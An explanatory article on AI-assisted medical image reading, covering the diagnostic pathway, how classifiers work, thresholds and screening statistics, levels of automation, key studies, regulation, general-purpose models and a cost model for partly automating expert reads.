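# Deep learning for medical diagnosis and the economics of partly automating expert image reading

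## How a medical image becomes a diagnosis, and which parts software can do

Medical imaging makes pictures of the inside of the body with X-rays, magnetic fields, ultrasound or ordinary light. The pictures are of little use until an expert interprets them. Radiologists, doctors who specialise in this work, interpret most scans and X-rays, and ophthalmologists interpret photographs of the retina. A read is one expert interpretation of one examination, ending in a report or a decision.

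Over the past decade, developers have built software that does part of the work of diagnosing disease from medical images. It uses deep learning, a technique in which a program learns patterns from many examples instead of following written rules. The software can sort images, mark suspicious spots, draft the report and, in a few settings, issue the result without a specialist. How much time or money it saves depends on where in the process it is used.

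### From referral to treatment

A patient in England sees a general practitioner (GP) about a cough that will not go away. The GP orders a chest X-ray, the usual first test when symptoms might mean lung cancer. A radiographer takes the X-ray, and the hospital's computer system adds it to a list of images waiting to be read. A radiologist or a specially trained radiographer opens the image, checks the reason for the request and any earlier images, and writes a report. Most reports go back to the GP with nothing alarming in them. If there is a suspicious shadow, the patient has a CT scan, which builds cross-sections of the chest from many X-rays, then visits a specialist clinic, usually has a biopsy, and starts treatment.

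Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, timed this sequence for 93,326 chest X-rays at five hospital groups of the National Health Service (NHS). On ordinary days, the median time to a report was 47 hours. Lung cancer was found in 0.6% of cases, and for those patients the median time was 46 days to diagnosis and 72.5 days to treatment. Waiting for the read accounted for about two days of the more than ten weeks before treatment.

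The study was a randomised trial of software that, on some days, moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the reading list. With the software on, the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to CT was 53 days either way, among everyone who had a CT, most of whom did not have cancer. The small differences in time to diagnosis and treatment were within chance. Woznitza and colleagues suspect that the hospitals had too little capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests. In an earlier study by members of the same team, a radiographer read each X-ray immediately and sent suspicious cases for CT the same day, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. That approach probably worked because it also reorganised what happened after the read.

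*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) lists possible uses for software at almost every step up to the report. Before the scan, software can check whether the requested test is appropriate, summarise the patient's history and choose the scanner settings. During the scan, it can turn raw signals into a picture. Afterwards, it can sort the images, mark abnormalities, suggest diagnoses, take measurements, draft the report and alert the care team to urgent results. These tools do not perform biopsies or free up appointments on the CT scanner.

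Langlotz estimates, by averaging two observational studies, that radiologists spend about two-thirds of their time performing and interpreting examinations and 5.5% choosing scan settings. In *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026) split the process into nine stages and found that research has a similar focus, with most published work on image analysis and reporting. They rate software for ordering tests as still in clinical validation, and software for billing as no further than the feasibility stage.

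### How an image classifier works

A deep network is a long chain of simple calculations with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The common type for images is the convolutional neural network, in which small filters slide across the pixels. Early filters typically respond to edges and textures, later ones combine these into more abstract patterns, and a final stage converts the patterns into a prediction. *CNN Sample-Size Effects Across Biomedical Datasets* explains that the network learns its filters from the data, whereas older methods relied on features that engineers designed by hand. To train the network, developers feed it images that experts have labelled, for instance "nodule" or "no nodule". For each image, the network returns a probability *p* that the finding is present, and a formula scores the error as −ln(*p*) if the finding is there and −ln(1 − *p*) if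 it is not. If there is a nodule, an output of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives an error of 2.3, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. An algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Developers usually start with a network that has already been trained on other images. In *Deep Learning-Based Objective Quantification of Nasopharyngeal Endoscopic Findings*, they started with one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and tuned it on pictures from inside the nose and throat. The tuned network returns a separate probability for each of four findings.

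The display the radiologist sees varies by product. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* describes chest X-ray software that shows a probability between 0 and 1 with a coloured heat map over the suspicious area, software that draws boxes, and software that gives each lesion a confidence score from 1 to 10. Output quality depends on the training images. A network trained on few patients can read those images perfectly and new ones poorly, and images from one hospital are usually not enough, according to *Computer-Aided Evaluation of Interstitial Lung Diseases*. Pooling images from several hospitals makes the collection more representative, but it also mixes image formats and raises privacy problems.

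### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

A probability is not yet a decision. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software calls a case positive. Two numbers then describe how well it does:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears: true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives).

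Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so the software finds more disease but also sets off more false alarms. Every choice of threshold involves this tradeoff.

Hospitals in Greater Manchester had to make this choice for a chest X-ray system that can detect 124 different findings. They chose which findings should send an X-ray to the front of the queue, and adding findings to the list has the same effect as lowering a threshold. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, compared three lists:

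| Findings that trigger priority | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of X-rays flagged | Flagged X-rays that show cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 90.0% | 10.8% | 8.4% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 79.1% | 21.6% | 4.4% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 2.6% |

Going from the shortest list to the longest would catch about 9 more cancers among 13,802 X-rays and add 3,735 false alarms, or roughly 400 for each extra cancer. The hospitals' clinicians chose the middle list. The sensitivities are probably too high, because Bramley and colleagues measured them only on cancers that the original human reader had already identified as an abnormality. The other columns depend on the assumption that 1% of the referred patients had a detectable cancer.

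Researchers compare systems without fixing a threshold by using the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports an AUC of 0.928 for one commercial system on Norwegian screening mammograms (breast X-rays), and 0.928 and 0.921 for two rival products. A clinic cannot work out its false-alarm rate from the AUC, because the AUC covers many thresholds that no clinic would use.

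### A screening example

Screening means testing people who have no symptoms, and nearly all of them are healthy. Suppose 10,000 people attend, 60 of them have the disease, and the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5%.

| | Has the disease | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 48 | 149 | 197 |
| Test negative | 12 | 9,791 | 9,803 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

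The test finds 48 of the 60 cases. It also wrongly flags 1.5% of the 9,940 healthy people, or about 149. So about one in four of the 197 positive results is correct. A negative result is much more reliable, since only about one in 800 people who test negative has the disease.

There are so many false alarms mainly because most of the people tested are healthy, as Knowable Magazine explains for uncommon diseases in general. If 600 of the 10,000 had the disease instead of 60, more than three in four positives would be real. If there were still 60 cases but specificity fell from 98.5% to 90%, the test would produce 994 false alarms, and fewer than one in twenty positives would be real. Overall accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, is close to useless here, because a rule that declared everyone healthy would be right for 99.4% of people, compared with 98.4% for the test in the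 table.

The numbers in the example are realistic. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women. Radiologists using software had a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 98.5%. When two radiologists read each mammogram without the software, sensitivity was 73.8% and specificity was the same. At these rates, radiologists would find 48 of the 60 cases above with the software and 44 without it, with no extra false alarms. Both results describe a whole screening process that includes people, so they don't measure the software's performance by itself.

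Health economists judge whether 48 early diagnoses justify the alarms and the cost by measuring benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or two years at half of full health, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost of an option divided by the extra QALYs it yields. A programme that costs £300,000 more than existing care and yields 10 more QALYs has an ICER of £30,000. This falls within the range of £25,000 to £35,000 that NICE, England's assessment body, has used as its threshold since April 2026.

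### Degrees of automation

The share of the human read that software replaces depends on how it is used. In its most limited use, it only reorders the queue, as in the English lung cancer trial. The US regulation for such triage software, which FindLaw reproduces, limits it to notifying clinicians that an urgent image is waiting. The software does not point to any place in the image or remove any case from the list. Because radiologists still read every image, Langlotz assumes that triage saves 1% of reading time.

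Software can also mark findings by highlighting regions for the doctor to inspect. Companies have sold this software, called computer-aided detection, since the early 2000s. In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a newer version for chest X-rays that runs on a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). Marks can speed up a search for something small, but the radiologist has to check and dismiss the false ones. Langlotz assumes 5% less reading time for plain X-rays and no saving for other images, and calls the evidence for even the 5% figure weak.

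Software can also draft the report, which the radiologist then corrects and signs. Langlotz expects this to save about 20% of interpretation time across all types of image, with a range of 10% to 30%, although the published evidence he cites is a 15% productivity gain on plain X-rays. These products are at an early stage with US regulators. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covers a chest X-ray tool from the company Aidoc. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company statement from November, announces the same status for a competitor. The designation speeds up the agency's review but does not give a company permission to sell its product.

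Software can replace one of two readers only in programmes where two people read each image. In Germany's breast screening programme, for example, two radiologists interpret each mammogram independently, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes. The MASAI trial used software to decide which examinations needed two readers. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Those with a 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one, so a human still looked at every image.

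That stops being true when software clears normal cases. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced the first European certificate for doing this in breast screening. The software reports mammograms it classes as clearly normal without a radiologist reading them, and at least one radiologist reads every other examination, according to Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*. The certificate does not cover women with symptoms. The potential saving is large because most images are normal. Vara puts the share at around 97% of screening mammograms, and *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* cites rates of disease on chest X-rays of between 1% and 20%. Langlotz assumes that radiologists could stop reading half of mammograms and 40% of plain X-rays. The threshold matters more here than in anything described earlier,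 because no radiologist will see a cancer that scores below it.

In the most automated arrangement, software reads the image alone and issues both positive and negative results. For example, a nurse photographs the retina of a patient with diabetes, and the software returns a referral or an all-clear while the patient is still in the room.

Official categories do not exactly match these degrees. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes American doctors use for billing. Its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts software by its output. Assistive software supplies relevant data and leaves the interpretation to a doctor. Augmentative software produces something new, such as a risk score, that the doctor uses in making a judgement. Autonomous software generates an interpretation independently, and the AMA divides it into three levels. At Level I a doctor must accept or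 reject the recommendation, at Level II the software acts unless a doctor cancels in time, and at Level III it acts at once and continues until a doctor intervenes. A product can therefore be classed as autonomous for billing even though a doctor must approve every decision it leads to.

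## Why medical imaging is so often named as a high-value use of deep learning

People usually rank reading medical images among the most promising uses of deep learning. Google Research's 2016 post *Deep Learning for Detection of Diabetic Eye Disease* made the case for using it on one disease. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors can treat the damage if they catch it early, but otherwise it can cause permanent blindness. Many places where diabetes is common have no specialist who can detect the damage.

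The general argument has five premises:

1. Medical images are already digital, and hospitals have huge numbers of them.
2. Old reports describe what each image shows, so they can supply the labels for training.
3. Reading is pattern recognition, with an answer that someone can check.
4. The people who do it are expensive and scarce.
5. Finding disease earlier makes patients healthier.

All five premises are plausible, but only the first holds almost everywhere with modern hospitals. The others hold only for some diseases. The argument also requires that software that works in one hospital will work in the next, a premise its supporters often leave out.

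### Three early studies

Much of the confidence in this argument comes from three studies published within twelve months of each other. The first came out in 2016, the year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists.

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), most of them at Google, trained a network on 128,175 photographs of the retina. A panel of 54 American ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded each photograph three to seven times. The researchers then used two new collections, of 9,963 and 1,748 images, to test how well the network detected disease serious enough to need a specialist. The correct answer for each image was the majority opinion of at least seven ophthalmologists. The network's AUC was 0.991 on the larger collection and 0.990 on the smaller one.

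medwireNews reported these figures as 99.1% and 99.0% accuracy, which is a different thing. At one threshold, sensitivity on the larger collection was 90.3% and specificity was 98.1%. At a lower one they were 97.5% and 93.4%, so the software missed about a quarter as many cases and raised more than three times as many false alarms. Gulshan and colleagues did not test whether patients did better, and they called for further research on that question.

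The same group soon found a problem with the labels it had used. In *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had retinal specialists discuss images until they agreed on a diagnosis. Measured against those diagnoses, a majority vote of ophthalmologists had a sensitivity of only 83.8% for moderate or worse disease. The group then tuned its network on a small number of agreed diagnoses and gave it sharper images, and the AUC rose from 0.934 to 0.986. This suggests that better labels for a few images can be more useful than poor labels for many.

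In *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 129,450 images and compared it with 21 dermatologists. They had a firmer standard to work with because biopsies had confirmed the diagnoses of the lesions used in the comparison. The two tasks were to tell common skin cancers from harmless growths and melanomas from moles. The dermatologists had to decide whether to biopsy or treat the lesion, or to reassure the patient. The network did about as well as they did, with an AUC of 0.96 for the common cancers and 0.94 for photographs of melanoma.

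Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues later showed how much this kind of result depends on the choice of images. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), they tested three existing skin-diagnosis programs on 656 images they had collected, covering a range of skin tones and uncommon diseases. The programs' AUCs were 27% to 36% lower than in their original tests, and all three did worse on dark skin than on light. Further training on the new images closed the gap between skin tones, so the original training images were at least partly at fault.

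In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) applied a neural network to detecting pneumonia, using a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They claimed that it outperformed practising radiologists, based on a comparison with four radiologists on 420 X-rays. The comparison used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. The network scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, although the best of the four scored 0.442.

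Those scores are low because the study had no independent record of who had pneumonia. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored the network against each of the four radiologists in turn and averaged the results. They scored each radiologist against the other three and the network. A high F1 therefore meant agreeing with the other readers, which for each radiologist included the network being tested. The radiologists also worked without the patient's history or a side view, and the researchers note that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need the side view. The difference of 0.051 was statistically significant, with a confidence interval of 0.005 to 0.084. The results suggest that the network's readings for pneumonia resembled radiologists' readings about as closely as radiologists' readings resemble each other's. That was impressive in 2017, but it does not show that the network was better than radiologists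 at diagnosis.

### Plentiful images, doubtful labels

The supply of images has grown since then. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used nearly a million brain and nerve imaging studies from about 450,000 patients, all from one health system, Michigan Medicine. Each study came with a radiologist's report. Radiology has stored images together with experts' conclusions about them for thirty years, and few other professions have comparable records.

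Developers outside a hospital usually cannot access its image archives, and the public collections are less useful than their size suggests. *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* (Peng, 2025) describes diverse, high-quality imaging datasets as relatively few, and those with expertly classified findings as even fewer.

Training labels can be extracted from existing radiology reports, which is far cheaper than paying specialists to mark up a million scans. The labels on CheXNet's training images came from a program that searched the text of reports, and no doctor looked at the images again. Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 models to turn reports into 740,000 training questions and answers. But a report is a message from one doctor to another, and it may omit a condition that both already know about. A program that assumes unmentioned conditions are absent will then label a sick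 patient as healthy.

A radiologist's report is also an opinion, and radiologists can disagree about the same image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three board-certified radiologists looked at 80 chest X-rays and judged whether a particular finding was present. According to the dataset's labels, it was present in all 80. The radiologists agreed with the labels in 81%, 59% and 74% of cases. Their agreement with each other was 0.268 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had selected these X-rays using the answers of four AI systems, so a hospital's everyday images might cause less disagreement.

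Software can learn to detect disease that readers missed if its training labels don't depend on readers' opinions, and such labels are easier to get for some diseases than others. A biopsy can show whether a mole was a melanoma, and a cancer registry can show which women with clear mammograms developed breast cancer soon afterwards. Most X-ray archives have no comparable check for pneumonia, and software trained on readers' opinions will tend to learn their mistakes as well.

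### One finding and a whole report

The third premise is that a read answers a yes-or-no question. Some reads come close to this. A screening mammogram leads to a decision on whether to recall the woman, and a retinal photograph leads to a referral or an all-clear. This helps explain why automation has gone furthest in those two areas.

Most radiology is more complicated than checking an image for one disease. A doctor who requests a chest X-ray for suspected pneumonia also expects to hear about a broken rib, an enlarged heart or a misplaced tube. The radiologist compares the image with last year's and decides which changes matter to this patient. CheXNet's extended version covered 14 findings, and the system that Greater Manchester's hospitals use covers 124. A brain MRI is harder still because one examination can contain hundreds of slices from several scans with different settings.

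Combining many narrow detectors does not solve the problem, because their false alarms add up. Suppose a hospital runs 14 detectors, each with a specificity of 95%, and their errors are independent. The chance that a normal X-ray passes all of them is 0.95^14, or about 49%. About half of healthy patients would therefore set off at least one alarm, and a radiologist would have to deal with each one. In practice the errors overlap, so the share of healthy patients with an alarm would be somewhat lower.

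Report-drafting software is designed to cover everything at once. Aidoc has studied its version, which is still investigational, on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Drafted reports are also harder to check. Two reports on the same scan can both be acceptable but differ in what they mention and how strongly they state it, so a reviewer can't simply count right and wrong answers.

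### Moving to a new hospital

Software trained on one hospital's images can do much worse on another's. In the best-known demonstration, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on CheXNet's public collection and X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

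About a third of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% in the public collection, and networks could identify the hospital from an image almost perfectly. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled images, so the network could score well partly by recognising the hospital. This is no help with images from Indiana, but an ordinary test on held-back images from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because recognising the hospital works there too.

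Diagnostic software does not always perform worse at a new hospital. Google's retinal software did equally well, by AUC, on both of its test collections. But errors can change even when the AUC does not. If all the scores at a new hospital shift up or down but keep their order, the AUC stays the same, while a threshold set at the old hospital produces a different number of misses and false alarms.

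In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported an unusually broad test of software outside its home hospital. They trained their model, Neuro-VL, only on Michigan scans, then tested it on later Michigan scans and on 24 public collections spanning 21 countries, with 31,975 questions about where an abnormality was, what it looked like and what disease it was. Across 17 combinations of task and data source, Neuro-VL beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 16, by an average of 15.9 percentage points, and an earlier specialised brain-scan model in all 17, by an average of 23 points.

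This is good evidence that training on one health system's records can produce software that is useful elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about how much the software's performance drops, because software can outperform its rivals abroad and still score lower than it did at home. Many of the correct answers also came from radiologists' reports, which have the drawbacks described above. A hospital in another country would still need to test the software on its own patients before relying on it.

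### Scarce labour and early detection

The high cost of specialists and their scarcity are separate reasons to value image-reading software. Where specialists are plentiful and well paid, software is valuable if it saves some of their time. In places with no specialists, it is valuable if it reads images that would otherwise go unread. Rajpurkar and colleagues appealed to scarcity when they cited an estimate that two-thirds of the world's population lacks access to diagnostic radiology. Software that is worth buying in one setting may not be worth buying in the other, and a study of time saved in a Boston hospital is poor evidence of its value to a clinic with no radiologist.

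Early detection helps patients only if the disease is visible before it does serious harm, treatment works better at that stage, and the patient gets the treatment. Diabetic eye disease meets the first two conditions well, which is partly why Google chose it. The third is often not met. In the English lung cancer trial, faster X-ray reports did not get patients to a CT scan sooner.

Earlier detection can also lengthen measured survival without lengthening life. Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70 whatever doctors do. If they diagnose him at 67, he survives for three years after diagnosis. If software helps them find the cancer at 65, he survives for five, but he still dies at 70. Screening also finds some slow cancers that would never have caused symptoms, and treating those can only do harm. To show a benefit, a study has to measure deaths, advanced disease or another outcome that patients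 would notice.

Very few AI medical devices have been tested for their effect on patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and the medical literature for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had a study of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search may have missed trials that did not name the product, and it covers all AI devices, including some outside imaging. Even if ten times as many devices had an outcome study, about 98% would not. Early detection by software may still help patients, but for most products nobody has tested whether it does.

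### What the US regulator has authorised

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices, and people often cite it as proof that imaging is where AI in medicine works. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,614 entries in the September 2026 version. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, or 76%, and cardiology is second with 154. Authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025.

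Radiology's lead has narrowed slightly. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that its share of new authorisations peaked at 85.5% in 2020 to 2022 and fell to 77.5% in 2023 to 2025. They mention early digitisation, large labelled datasets and a well-defined task as the usual explanations for the concentration, which are close to the first three premises above. They add the commercial explanation that scanner makers can sell AI as an extra layer on equipment hospitals already own. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) puts GE HealthCare first in radiology with 120 authorisations and Siemens Healthineers second with 89.

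The FDA's list is a poor measure of how much image reading is done by software. An updated version of an old product can count as a new entry, and the radiology category includes software for planning radiotherapy, which does not diagnose disease. The FDA compiles the list by looking for AI-related terms in public documents and warns that it is incomplete. 96% of the devices came through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a new clinical trial. Authorisation also does not mean that any hospital uses the product. The count shows that companies find imaging software practical to build and get past the regulator, which supports the early premises much more than the last one.

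### General-purpose models

Every study discussed so far except the Michigan one concerns software built for particular image-reading tasks. Since about 2023, companies have also sold general-purpose models that accept images as well as text, and anyone can show one an X-ray and ask what is wrong. Mesko reports that none of the devices on the FDA's list uses generative AI, the technology behind these models. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI.

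These models have improved quickly. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested AI models and human readers, from first-year trainees to senior radiologists, on a set of deliberately difficult cases. In September 2025 every major model scored below the trainees. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reported scores of 51% for Google's new model, 45% for the trainees and 83% for board-certified radiologists.

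By November 2026 the models' lead over beginners was larger, at least in pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope. *CaseScope* (2026) tested models and doctors on 120 cases. On multiple-choice questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 77.5%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.8%, and two first-year residents averaged 60%. When they had to name the exact diagnosis without options, Sonnet scored 67.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 42.5%, and the residents 40%, so most of GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage over the residents came from having the correct answer among the options.

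Other tests give reasons to distrust a single headline score. The company Mercor wrote 200 new questions in the style of a public test of medical image reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.7% on them, compared with 79.5% on the original test. The new questions may be harder, or the old ones may have been in the model's training data. In the study of 80 chest X-rays, a control system that received only text agreed with the labels 83.8% of the time, more often than any of the three radiologists. The correct answer was always yes, so the system could score well just by tending to answer yes.

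*From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (September 2026) tested how well models could decide from breast images which cases needed a biopsy. ChatGPT-5.2's sensitivity looks respectable at 85.5%, but its specificity was only 52.9% because it recommended a biopsy in 33 of the 70 cases that did not need one.

In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic. Each case was chosen because it had a feature that experienced doctors expected to mislead a model, so the results don't give an error rate for ordinary X-rays. Expert graders passed 47 of the 224 answers, or 21%, and no system passed more than 8 cases. The systems often made the same mistakes. All seven missed the same second fracture on one hip image, and on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases most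 of them picked the same wrong option, so asking a second model would often have given false reassurance.

The models are also poor at identifying cases they are likely to get wrong. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a second version of the RadLE test, with 200 cases and 16 models. Each model had to rate its confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". Many gave wrong findings with full confidence. A hospital that wants software to handle the easy cases and pass on the hard ones needs models that report low confidence or decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong.

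Zhao and colleagues found a related weakness in GPT-5.4, which was no longer OpenAI's newest model when their study appeared. They gave it 246 brain MRIs showing either a tumour or a stroke, along with a suggested diagnosis. GPT-5.4's interpretation fitted the true diagnosis in 99.6% of cases when the suggestion was correct, but in 44.5% when it was wrong. For Neuro-VL, whose training included examples of correcting false assumptions, the rate fell from 95.1% to 90.2%. This weakness matters in practice because doctors routinely write the disease they suspect on the request form, and they are sometimes wrong.

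## What it costs to automate part of a read

Software that makes mistakes can still be worth buying if it saves a specialist enough work. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, built an economic model of when this is true, with radiology as their running example. In the model, a firm chooses how much to automate, and they find that partial automation often costs least. This finding is convincing for a hospital that builds software for its own use, but much less so for one that buys from a company with hundreds of customers.

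### The cost with and without software

Without software, the yearly cost of reading is

w × τ × Y

where w is the hourly wage, τ is the time each decision takes and Y is the number of decisions in a year. If a radiologist costs $180 an hour and spends four minutes on a read, each read costs $12.

With software, the cost becomes

[δ(1 − r) + (1 − δ)] × w × τ × Y + κ(a, Y)

Here δ is the share of the work that software could do in principle, which for a radiologist is mostly looking at images. The rest, 1 − δ, includes checking the patient's notes and phoning the referring doctor. The software saves a proportion r of the automatable share, and the human still does the remainder of that share. The last term, κ, is the cost of building and running software of accuracy a for Y decisions. Subtracting the cost with software from the cost without it shows that software pays for itself when δ × r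 × w × τ × Y is greater than κ.

Li and colleagues call r = 1 full automation, but it covers only the automatable share of the work, δ. If δ is 0.6, a "fully automated" read still has 40% of its old labour cost, because someone has to do the work other than looking at the image.

Most of κ consists of engineers' salaries, labelled training images and computing for training, which do not depend on how many images the hospital reads. Only the computing for each new image grows with volume, and Li and colleagues treat that cost as small. They base the engineering cost on an IBM project that took $2.14 million to set up and $295,000 a year to maintain, in 2024 dollars, or about $3.5 million over five years. That project forecast time series and did not involve images, so it is a rough guide to what a hospital would spend.

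### Why the last few errors are expensive

To find out how κ depends on accuracy, Li and colleagues ran a scaling experiment, which measures how a network's errors shrink as its developers put more into it. They took a network that could already recognise everyday objects and tuned it to new sorting tasks in 80 different settings. The tasks had between 2 and 500 categories, and the researchers varied the number of training images, the length of training and the size of the network. They then fitted a formula to the results:

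error = constant × (α/D^x + β/T^y + σ/M^z + G)

D is the number of training images, T the number of training steps and M the size of the network. The other symbols are constants that depend on the number of categories. The formula accounted for 96% of the variation in held-back results.

The exponents x, y and z make accuracy expensive. For a task with 500 categories, x is 0.44, so a developer needs about 4.8 times as many images to halve the part of the error that comes from having too few images. Halving it again takes about 23 times the original number. Adding images does not reduce the other two parts of the error.

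Li and colleagues also worked out how much labour a small and a medium system would save, counting perfect accuracy as 100%:

| Categories in the task | Labour saved, small system | Labour saved, medium system |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| 10 | 86.0% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 69.5% | 89.4% |
| 500 | 35.1% | 75.1% |

The medium system uses four times the images and roughly a hundred times the training computation. This more than doubles the labour saved on the hardest task. On a yes-or-no task it adds 11 percentage points, and the software is still imperfect.

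Reading an image is even harder to automate when it has many possible findings. Li and colleagues assume a separate detector for each finding, each with its own data and computing costs, and they divide the permitted errors among the detectors. To match radiologists who make a mistake on 5% of chest X-rays, software that looks for 124 findings, like the system in Greater Manchester, would need detectors that are each wrong no more than 0.04% of the time.

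The experiments all used photographs of ordinary objects rather than medical images, and the cost calculations assume images of 256 by 256 pixels, a much lower resolution than a mammogram's. The general shape of the curve probably holds for medical images, since earlier studies of other networks found similar diminishing returns, but the slope for a mammogram or a brain scan could be quite different.

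### From accuracy to working time

In this model, accuracy has value only when it saves someone time. Li and colleagues connect accuracy to time using entropy, which measures how uncertain an answer is before anyone looks at the image. Entropy is the sum of −p × ln(p) over all the possible answers, where p is the probability of each. A finding that is as likely to be present as absent has an entropy of 0.69, and a choice among 500 equally likely answers has one of 6.2.

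The software removes some of the uncertainty and leaves the rest. What it leaves is the average of the −ln(p) error used to train image classifiers. Human experts are not perfect either, so they also leave some. The share of labour saved is then

r = (entropy of the task − what the software leaves) ÷ (entropy of the task − what the expert leaves)

Suppose the task starts at 0.69, a radiologist would reduce it to 0.10, and the software reduces it to 0.30. The software removes 0.39 of the 0.59 that the radiologist would remove, so r is about 0.66, and the radiologist does the remaining third of the work.

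Automating only part of a read can be cheapest because each unit of uncertainty the software removes saves the same amount of labour but costs more to remove than the last. A hospital should keep paying for better software until the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves. If the software matches the expert before that point, full automation is cheapest. If not, partial automation is cheapest, provided the total saving covers the fixed costs. If the saving doesn't cover them, the hospital should buy nothing.

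The weakest assumption is that working time falls in proportion to uncertainty. The evidence for it comes from experiments in which people made quick choices or read words, not scans. In screening, if 60 in 10,000 women have cancer, the entropy of "cancer or not" is only 0.037 nats, about a nineteenth of the figure for even odds. But a radiologist still has to search the whole image, because she doesn't know where a cancer might be.

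The same problem affects r. Even if software puts the probability that a mammogram is normal near 100%, it saves very little time if the radiologist must still examine the image before signing. Langlotz therefore assumes a much smaller saving for triage than for clearing normal mammograms, although the same network could do both with the same accuracy. So r depends at least as much on what the rules let the radiologist skip as on how good the software is.

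Li and colleagues also assume that the human continues exactly where the software stops. People may not work that way. Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar concluded from an experiment with radiologists that it is rarely best for a human to read with the software's help.

### Estimates for the American economy

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 American occupations, from inspecting baggage to identifying animals. They surveyed 3,778 people about how often workers get these tasks wrong, averaging ten answers per task. The respondents came from an online survey platform and had to be familiar with the occupation, but some were probably not experts. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate how many decisions and categories each task involves and how much of it is visual, and five researchers checked its answers.

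If every firm builds its own software, automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of the pay for the visual parts of these tasks. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points and full automation for 2.4. Over 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small.

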